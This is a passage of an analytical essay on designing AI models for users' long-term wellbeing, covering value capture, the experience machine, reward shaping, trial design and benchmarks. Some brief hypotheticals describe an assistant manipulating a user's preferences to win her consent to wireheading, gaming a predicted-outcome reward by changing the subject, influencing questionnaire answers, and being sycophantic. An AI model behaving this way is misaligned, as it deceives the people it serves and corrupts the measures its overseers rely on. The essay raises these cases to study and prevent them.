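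The same thing could happen with a mood tracker, though Nguyen's examples do not include one. Suppose the accountant uses an app that reports her average mood each week. She rates most days at 6, but on Sundays she visits her father in hospital and rates the day at 3, so her average is about 5.6. If she stops visiting, her average rises to 6. The improvement is real, because she does feel better on Sundays. If she has also begun to judge her life by the weekly report, her life satisfaction will rise too, and an assistant that tracked both measures would detect no problem. A habit tracker can similarly lead her to cut short a call with her sister so that she can write in her journal before midnight and keep her streak.

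It is hard to explain what is wrong with value capture, because people often choose it. They buy step counters, for example, because the numbers will motivate them. Nguyen is undecided about whether capture violates autonomy. He argues instead that people need to fit their values to their own lives by trying them out and noticing what happens. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance through the standard grades of difficulty and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and doing them gracefully, and came home restored and happy. Someone who accepts a ready-made score gives up this adjustment.

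On this argument, a mood tracker could do more good than a step counter, because boredom and enjoyment are the signals people need to adjust their values. A record showing that the accountant dreads every audit could help her rethink what she wants from work, but only while she treats her mood as evidence about her life. Once she aims for a high average mood, she has a reason to drop anything worthwhile that makes her sad.

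### The experience machine

In all these cases the person may really end up happier. Whether something has still gone wrong depends on whether happiness is all that matters in a life, and Nozick's experience machine is the usual test. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, people can enter for the rest of their lives and will not remember having done so. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. The argument runs like this:

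1. If only pleasure matters to wellbeing, a more pleasant life in the machine is better for someone than a less pleasant real one.
2. Most people would refuse to enter.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters in itself.
4. So pleasure is probably not the only thing that matters.

The third step has to be an inference to the best explanation, because a majority can value something that is not valuable. Many critics therefore look for another explanation of why people refuse.

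The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suggested status quo bias, a preference for whatever one already has, and tested this by reversing the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man in sunglasses comes to the door, apologises, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. If people cared mainly about reality, most should say yes. Rowland (2017) reports the results, along with those of later tests, in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*.

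| Version | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original, tested by Dan Weijers | 16% |
| Already in the machine; real life is in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Already in the machine; real life is as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Choosing for a stranger; the machine is much more pleasant | 54.5% |
| Choosing for a stranger; both lives are equally pleasant | Just under 10% |

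De Brigard's version does not remove status quo bias, because life in the machine is now the familiar one. People may also have had a good reason to stay. *Experience machine experiments* cites Basil Smith's suggestion that they wanted to keep their existing relationships.

Weijers tried to avoid the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in the machine and half in reality. A narrow majority chose the machine for him, but nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences had happened in it. When Rowland made the two lives equally enjoyable, 73 of 81 people chose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

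Rowland's test also has a weakness, because Boris lost nothing by choosing reality. Someone who gave reality only a tiny weight would still have chosen it. Together, the results best fit a view Rowland describes, in which people value both pleasure and reality and will give up reality for enough pleasure. The tests do not show how much pleasure is enough, and the samples were small, with about 80 people in each of the tests by Weijers and Rowland.

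In another reply on behalf of hedonism, Matthew Silverstein argues that all our desires develop because of the pleasure they bring, so even the wish to stay in reality is evidence for the importance of pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that most people knowingly choose the less pleasant life, so Silverstein has to assume an unconscious desire for pleasure that nobody has demonstrated. A weaker claim is more plausible, that some people may refuse to enter the machine out of fear, as others avoid the dentist. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study seemed to reject some part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

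Designers can learn from this debate without settling it. If there is a fair chance that reality matters, a system that aims only at happiness could cause a loss that no happiness score would reveal, because people in the machine would report that all was well. Aiming to satisfy preferences instead would not prevent this. The minority who want to enter the machine would be better off inside by that standard, and a system that could influence preferences could turn that minority into a majority.

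### Does autonomy do all the work?

One answer is to measure more than happiness, but adding a single good such as health is not enough. In *What should we want from machines?*, Acemoglu imagines a drug called fantasia that makes people healthier, happier and longer-lived, but also leads them to withdraw from work, politics and one another. A system that aimed at both health and happiness would recommend fantasia. Acemoglu thinks most people would reject it, though he did not survey them.

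A wireheaded accountant would have plenty of pleasure but no friendships, achievements or knowledge, which the objective-goods theory also counts as good for her. The AI Safety Book presents this theory as a way to rule out wireheading. But if knowledge is good for her whether or not she wants it, the theory seems to permit a system to force her to study physics every evening. The book therefore suggests adding autonomy, her ability to shape and plan her own life, to the list of goods. Forced lessons would reduce her autonomy, and probably her happiness too.

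The book then questions its own answer, because if autonomy and happiness can veto every other good, it is unclear whether the others matter at all.

Forced physics lessons support the worry, because the value of knowledge doesn't change the verdict. Other cases do not, because autonomy limits what a system may do to a person without settling what would be good for her. Suppose the accountant would be equally willing to take an evening class or play a computer game, and would enjoy them equally. Autonomy and happiness give an adviser no reason to suggest one over the other, but knowledge does. Or suppose she freely decides, with full information, to spend the rest of her life in the experience machine. Her autonomy and happiness both count in favour of letting her, so anyone who thinks she would be losing something has to appeal to friendship, achievement or contact with reality.

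A system must treat a person's consent as a condition for wireheading her, rather than as one more item in a sum. Suppose it adds up five goods (happiness, friendship, achievement, knowledge and autonomy), each on a scale from 0 to 10. An ordinary life with 6 for each scores 30, and wireheading, which provides only happiness, scores at most 10. But if the happiness scale has no upper limit, a machine that could produce 31 points of pleasure would have a reason to wirehead her by force. Requiring her consent prevents this however much pleasure the machine can produce.

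But the value of consent depends on how the person's preferences were formed. An assistant could spend a year persuading the accountant that real friendships are overrated and then ask whether she would like to enter the machine. She would say yes, and the system would have met the consent condition. To rule this out, designers need to decide which influences on her preferences are legitimate, a question Carroll and colleagues could not answer with a formula.

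They do suggest letting people's preferences cover how a machine may influence them. In January, the accountant could tell her assistant that it may help her worry less about work but may not talk her out of wanting a transfer. If she asks it in June to drop that rule, it will have to decide whether she changed her mind on her own or because of its influence.

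## Designs for a system that serves long-term wellbeing

Training a chatbot on approval gives it little incentive to tell the accountant anything she does not want to hear. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore argue that companies should offer at least one mode, which users could choose to switch on, that is trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing. The proposal covers personal matters such as relationships, habits and hard decisions. Anderson and colleagues still consider immediate approval a reasonable target for coding or summarising documents.

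### An opt-in wellbeing mode

A system designed for long-term wellbeing would measure success by delayed outcomes, such as whether an accountant who uses it regrets a decision weeks later or has made progress towards a goal she chose. Its training would also limit harm to people who don't get to rate its responses, such as the manager who receives an email it helped her write.

Users would also choose a role for the assistant. In the table, the accountant wants to send an angry resignation letter tonight.

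| Role | What she is asking for | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | Do it | Writes the letter |
| Collaborator | Think with me | Goes through the reasons for and against sending it |
| Coach | Challenge me | Reminds her that she wanted another job first, and suggests waiting |

Anderson and colleagues think that today's chatbots act as concierges by default, even when people need one of the other roles. In the wellbeing mode, the assistant would have to give a brief reason for any objection, based on the evidence or on goals the user has stated. If it objected that the accountant had said in March that she wanted three months' savings before leaving, she could check whether she had said so. She could then overrule the assistant, change the goal or switch roles. The assistant would also separate sympathy from agreement, so it could tell her that being shouted at is awful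 without agreeing that her manager is plotting to get rid of her.

Some problems appear only over many messages, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, lost sleep, or reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. Anderson and colleagues want the assistant to respond in steps, slowing the conversation down, naming the pattern and offering another role before suggesting outside help.

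Nobody has yet tested the full proposal, so it is unclear how many people would choose a coach or keep one switched on. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, just over half of participants preferred to continue with a sycophantic chatbot rather than a neutral or challenging one. An opt-in mode may mostly attract people who already welcome criticism.

### Short-term help and long-term cost

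*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) defines "alignment myopia" as training models on immediate preferences while neglecting longer-term effects. The paper, written mostly by Google researchers, compares short-term benefits with long-term risks in four areas: thinking skills, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. For example, a chatbot that is always patient may comfort a lonely person in the short term but make them less tolerant of friends who aren't always patient.

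The evidence for the risks of AI varies in strength. In a year-long study of cancer specialists, AI first raised productivity and then gradually eroded expertise. Other risks, such as damage to a society's shared memory, are still speculation.

The two groups differ over everyday tasks. If the accountant asks for help with a spreadsheet, Anderson and colleagues would accept her approval as the measure of success. Denton and colleagues would also want to know whether she is losing the skill to spot the assistant's mistakes. The abstention experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some support to the broader view, because loneliness fell among people who had used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. A wellbeing mode that covered only personal advice would miss an effect like that.

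Laukkonen and colleagues propose a positive alignment agenda in which flourishing is "user-authored", so one person could choose a system that simply follows instructions and another could choose one that holds them to longer-term aims. Their technical proposals cover every stage of building a model.

| Stage | Proposal | In the accountant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training text | Add examples of good conduct from many cultures, as well as removing toxic text | The model learns from mentors who disagree kindly |
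| Training on feedback | Reward qualities such as honesty and helpfulness separately | A comforting but false reply loses points even if she likes it |
| Memory | Give lasting goals priority over impulsive requests | Her plan to save before resigning survives one bad afternoon |
| Evaluation | Follow users over time | Researchers check whether she can now handle a hard meeting alone |

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that training towards good outcomes might also steer models away from sycophancy and similar faults, so developers would not have to fix each one separately. They draw an analogy with psychology, where methods for building people's strengths have also reduced psychiatric symptoms. The analogy is a reason to try the approach, but not evidence about language models.

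### Training on outcomes that arrive late

Suppose the accountant exchanges 200 messages with her assistant over a month, and her life satisfaction then rises by a point. The developers can't tell from that one number which replies helped, or whether the rise came from a new manager. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It gets worse as the delay between reply and outcome grows, because more things happen in between. If one kind of reply raised later satisfaction by 0.02 SD, detecting the effect would take about 39,000 people per group, according to the planning formula used earlier.

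Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to train a model on long-term outcomes, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | What developers score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Markers in single replies | Behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing | Checking that the markers predict real benefits |
| Predicted outcome | How a second model expects the conversation to turn out | Past conversations with known outcomes |
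| Whole trajectories | Which of two complete conversations led to a better outcome | Weeks or months of waiting for each result |

If someone keeps asking whether a date who has gone quiet is still interested, it may be reasonable each time to reassure them that the person is probably busy, but weeks of this can delay an honest look at the situation. Developers could instead reward individual replies that help the user live with uncertainty or consider the other person's point of view. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest checking whether users feel more autonomous, competent and connected to others, and whether they learn to do a task themselves while getting help with it.

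These markers are quick to score but easy to misuse. Like other measures, they are subject to Goodhart's law and become less reliable when used as targets. For example, an assistant trained to encourage other points of view might keep asking the accountant how her manager feels, even when he is bullying her.

**Predicted outcomes.** A second model reads the conversation so far and predicts the eventual result, such as the user's satisfaction at a follow-up. Developers can then reward each reply for how much it changes the prediction. A method called potential-based shaping does this without changing which behaviour is best:

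r′ₜ = rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the original reward at step t, Φ(sₜ) is the outcome predicted at that step, and γ is the discount factor applied to later rewards. The table uses invented scores out of 10, with γ = 1. The only original reward is the accountant's satisfaction at the follow-up.

| What the assistant does | Prediction at the start | After one reply | After two replies | Real score at follow-up |
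|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests waiting a day | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Drafts an angry email | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |

Suggesting a day's wait earns +1 and +0.5 for the two replies. At the follow-up, the real score of 7 replaces the prediction of 6.5, which adds another 0.5 and brings the total to 2. Drafting the email earns −1, +0.5 and −0.5, a total of −1. The totals differ by 3 points, just as the real scores do, because the predictions in the middle cancel out:

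total shaped reward = real outcome − prediction at the start

The starting prediction is the same whatever the assistant does, so the better conversation still has the higher total, even when the prediction is poor. The assistant gets useful feedback after its first reply instead of weeks later, though a poor prediction may slow its learning.

The guarantee holds only if the reward includes the score from the real follow-up. Suppose the second model has learned that conversations about a sick parent tend to end badly. If the company skips the follow-up and rewards the assistant only when the model's prediction rises, the assistant gains by changing the subject whenever the accountant mentions her father. Including the real score cancels that gain.

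Shaping also doesn't correct a bad target. If the follow-up measures how much the accountant likes her assistant, the angry email might score 9 and the advice to wait 7. The assistant would then learn to write angry emails, and shaping would help it learn this faster. Anderson and colleagues likewise note that the method helps with assigning credit, but someone still has to choose what counts as a good outcome.

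Developers could compare complete conversations instead of scoring individual replies. They could use the same loss as for ranked pairs of scenarios, and prefer a conversation that left someone with little regret to one that ended in "I wish I'd seen it sooner". But the two conversations usually come from different people. If one person has a kinder manager, her conversation may rank higher whatever her assistant did. Developers can reduce this problem by randomly assigning people to different versions of the assistant. Regret is also an imperfect guide if the assistant has changed what people want.

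A cheaper alternative is to leave the training unchanged and add roles, warnings and instructions to the finished product. Anderson and colleagues expect the effects of training for approval to keep counteracting these additions. They may be right about long conversations, but in several of the trials described earlier, instructions alone changed a chatbot's behaviour considerably. A company could test this approach before paying for years of outcome data.

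### One score, minimum levels and independent checks

Whichever method developers use, they have to decide how to combine several outcomes. Suppose a company compares two new versions of the accountant's assistant with the current one. The invented figures are changes in standard deviations.

| Version | Life satisfaction | Affect | Contact with other people | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.20 | +0.15 | −0.25 | +0.10 |
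| B | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.08 |

A company that maximises the sum will choose A. If it also requires that no outcome fall by more than 0.10 SD, it will choose B. Ruan and colleagues recommend a rule of this kind. They would expand the use of an AI system only if it meets five conditions:

- It improves flourishing overall, compared with what would have happened without it.
- No important area of flourishing falls below an agreed minimum.
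- No group of people suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
- The system does at least as well as other feasible designs.

These conditions matter because Ruan and colleagues also propose an objective that adds flourishing (F) to profit or output (Π):

R = αΠ + βF

With equal weights and no safeguards, a gain of 3 in profit would outweigh a loss of 2 in flourishing.

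Under a minimum level, a system can still cause as much loss as the rule allows, and those losses can add up. If each update may reduce contact by 0.10 SD compared with the previous version, five updates could reduce it by 0.50 SD without breaking the rule. The company therefore has to compare every version with the same fixed baseline. Setting minimum levels for more measures also makes false alarms more likely. If each of six independent measures has a 5% chance of signalling a harm that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

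Using several measures still helps because a system that games one may not affect the others. The company can strengthen this check by keeping some measures out of training. If users' questionnaire scores rise but they take as many sick days as before and their friends notice no improvement, the assistant may have learned to influence the questionnaire answers.

Anderson and colleagues want companies to use follow-up answers first for evaluation and later, once researchers have validated them, for training. That is sensible, but answers used in training no longer provide an independent check, so the company needs to keep another measure out of training. It also has to avoid using that measure to choose among dozens of versions of the system, because doing so would make it a target too.

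### A measurement plan for the accountant's assistant

van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert (2024), in *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence*, offer a general process. Designers study the setting, choose measures of wellbeing, design a change and put it into practice, measuring its effects throughout so that they can correct it. Novice designers tried the method, and experts rated the resulting ideas moderately high for feasibility, desirability and likely benefit. These ratings do not show whether a finished system improved anyone's wellbeing, so the accountant's assistant would still need a trial.

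Suppose a company recruits employed adults who are unhappy at work and want help. An outside research group randomly assigns them to one of three groups for a year:

- the assistant in wellbeing mode
- the same assistant with its ordinary training
- written questions about their work and goals, with no AI coach.

Comparing the two assistants shows what the new training adds, and comparing the wellbeing mode with the written questions shows whether people need an AI coach. With 1,570 people per group completing the trial, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 SD between any two groups. If 30% drop out, the researchers need to recruit about 2,250 per group, or 6,750 in total.

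| Measure | Who answers | When | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | User | Before the trial, then monthly | Main target |
| Affect | User | One random day a week | Minimum level |
| Time with others, and satisfaction with it | User | Before the trial, then monthly | Minimum level |
| Whether her choices feel like her own | User | Before the trial, then at 3, 6 and 12 months | Minimum level |
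| Regret and progress after a major decision | User | After 1 and 6 months | Possible training signal |
| Sick days and employment | User, with records if she agrees | Before the trial, then at 6 and 12 months | Kept out of training |
| How she seems to be doing | A friend or relative who agrees to take part | Before the trial, then at 6 and 12 months | Kept out of training |

The questions go out on a fixed schedule, outside the chat. The researchers keep individual answers, and the company sees only group results during the trial. Afterwards, the company may train on answers from people who separately agreed to this.

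People in the written-question group may still use ChatGPT, so the trial does not measure the effect of going without AI. Ruan and colleagues consider it essential to have groups that abstain from AI, but few people would give it up for a year. The researchers could instead copy Zhao and colleagues and ask randomly chosen volunteers to stop using it for either two weeks or one day.

The company will probably update its model during the year. It can keep the trial versions fixed, which gives a clear result, but the software may be out of date by the end. Or it can update both assistants together so that they still differ only in training, which tests the training method across several models. Anderson and colleagues also want companies to rerun the same behavioural tests after every major update.

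The researchers decide before the trial which results will stop or change the system:

- If life satisfaction or affect is clearly lower with the wellbeing mode than with the ordinary assistant after three months, they stop the mode.
- If the data at six months cannot rule out a loss of more than 0.10 SD in contact or autonomy, the company does not offer the mode to more people.
- If unwanted unemployment is clearly higher with the wellbeing mode, the assistant stops suggesting resignation.
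- If life satisfaction rises but the measures kept out of training do not improve, the company does not train on the questionnaire until researchers have found out why.
- If the mode is no better than the written questions after a year, the company stops advertising it as good for wellbeing.

The employment rule can detect only fairly large harms. If 5% of the comparison group are out of work against their wishes, the smallest increase the trial can reliably detect is a little over 2 percentage points. The researchers also need stricter thresholds for early checks, because repeated checking makes a chance result more likely. The assistant should respond to individual emergencies without waiting for group results. If the accountant says she is thinking of suicide, it should immediately stop coaching and help her reach a person.

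An employer introducing AI would need a different plan, because workers may have no choice about using it. Ruan and colleagues imagine a firm that changes about 2,000 jobs over twelve months and compares departments that adopt AI early with those that adopt it later. In their example, output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. The firm then has to redesign the work before expanding the system, for instance by guaranteeing retraining or giving workers more say. The comparison is fairer if the firm chooses at random which departments go first. Once every department has adopted AI, the firm has no comparison group left for measuring slower effects.

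### Objections to a wellbeing mode

Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by making the mode optional and letting users overrule it. That is enough for most disagreements about a job or a diet. But they accept that defaults and labels still influence what people choose, and a button marked "better for you" would put pressure on anyone who preferred the ordinary version. People may also switch the coach off in the very situations where they had wanted its help. The accountant could ask in advance for a day's delay before the assistant sends any resignation letter, but holding her to that request means putting her earlier preferences above her present ones.

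Privacy is harder to protect because the mode needs to connect private conversations with what later happens in people's lives. Detecting lost sleep or growing dependence also requires analysing months of messages. Anderson and colleagues want companies to collect as little as possible, and only from users who agree. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking how. That is a good reason to measure outcomes, but not to let companies store them with users' names.

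Voluntary follow-ups also miss the people who do not answer, who may be less happy than those who do. Chasing them for answers would reduce this bias but intrude on their privacy.

Cultural bias can enter through the markers. A score that treats family pressure as a bad reason for a goal would count against the accountant's wish to become a partner for her parents' sake. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that Confucian traditions emphasise harmony and obligations within relationships, while Buddhist traditions seek freedom from craving. They suggest building models that communities can adapt to their own values. This would make a few companies less likely to impose one idea of a good life on everyone, but it could also let a community impose its idea on members who disagree. The accountant therefore needs to be able to reject her community's settings as well as the company's.

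The design of the mode does least to answer the objection about commercial incentives. Anderson and colleagues note that usage fees and retention targets reward continued conversation even when a person would be better off with less. Platformer makes the related point that OpenAI is trying to reduce emotional dependence among distressed users while also building products that people feel they cannot live without. Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what each mode optimises and how they test it. Disclosure would let outsiders catch a company breaking its promises, but it would not make it profitable for the company to keep them.

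Optimizing for longer-term outcomes doesn't solve the commercial problem by itself. Denton and colleagues describe how developers of recommendation systems moved from optimizing for clicks to optimizing for "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether people kept using the platform. A wellbeing mode could have the same problem if its developers treated renewed subscriptions as evidence that people's lives were better.

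### What companies say and what they test

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to serve users' longer-term interests. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it still counts frequent return visits as evidence of usefulness. The company introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions and said that ChatGPT should help people think through questions such as whether to leave a partner, without giving them an answer.

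*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave. Claude should consider people's long-term flourishing and avoid encouraging excessive engagement or reliance. The document accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection"; someone who needs a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn programming. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and avoid moralising. Anthropic uses the document in training, but Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to it.

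Beyond these statements of intent, the companies also test how their models behave. OpenAI developed guidelines for conversations that show signs of psychosis, mania and other serious mental health problems, and consulted clinicians about which problems to cover. heise's *ChatGPT*, a news article, reports that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of desired responses from 27% to 92% in one set of difficult mental health conversations, and from 77% to 91% in 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm.

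That is a large improvement by the company's own standards, but it does not show how many users recovered, sought help or felt better. Even a correct response could come too late or fail to persuade someone.

OpenAI has since added safeguards that cover more than a single reply. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for detecting risk that develops over time, which is close to what Anderson and colleagues want from a wellbeing mode. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company announced a planned feature to let adults name a trusted contact. It has also set up an expert council to help it "define and measure well-being", though it remains responsible for its decisions.

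Outside tests can reach less favourable conclusions. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested the product extensively and found failures in five key areas. These tests also examined the product rather than its effect on teenagers' wellbeing over time, but the testers did not work for the company selling it.

Companies have done less research on users' outcomes. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents joint work with the MIT Media Lab, including the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which every group used a chatbot. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) reported a study of about 2,000 Claude users. Their wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI, including how deliberately they used it, than to how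 much they used Claude. This finding is a reason to ask the accountant why she opens her assistant as well as how often. It does not show that more deliberate use would make her happier, because people whose lives are going well may find it easier to use AI deliberately.

### What wellbeing benchmarks measure

Benchmarks let developers compare models without waiting for people's lives to change. Ruan and colleagues describe the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores models' answers in seven areas, including relationships, health, money, meaning and faith. In its first test of 28 models, the weakest areas included faith, character and meaning.

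The benchmark's geometric mean only slightly limits how much strong results can hide a weak one. If a model scores 90 in six areas and 30 in the seventh, its ordinary average is 81 and its geometric mean is 77. A reader would learn more from the seven separate scores.

The choice of areas also reflects a view of the good life. A low score for faith may mean that a model serves religious users badly, or that it avoids raising religion with people who did not ask about it. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) names in its title the tradition by which it judges AI. This tells readers whose values a score represents, but it does not make the score suitable for everyone.

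Laukkonen and colleagues object that most current tests of this kind use a single question and answer. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses a simulated user who holds a longer conversation with each model. A judge then checks whether the model showed specific helpful behaviours and avoided specific harmful ones. This can reveal a chatbot that gives sensible advice at first but gives in after the accountant has complained for ten minutes. Because the accountant is simulated, the benchmark measures the model's behaviour but not its effect on a person's life.

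Researchers could test whether benchmark scores predict users' wellbeing by randomly assigning people to several models with high and low scores, as Kirk and colleagues did with chatbots of different levels of warmth, and following their wellbeing for some months. If people with the higher-scoring models did better, developers would have a reason to use the benchmark between trials. They would need to repeat the comparison after training models to score well on the benchmark.
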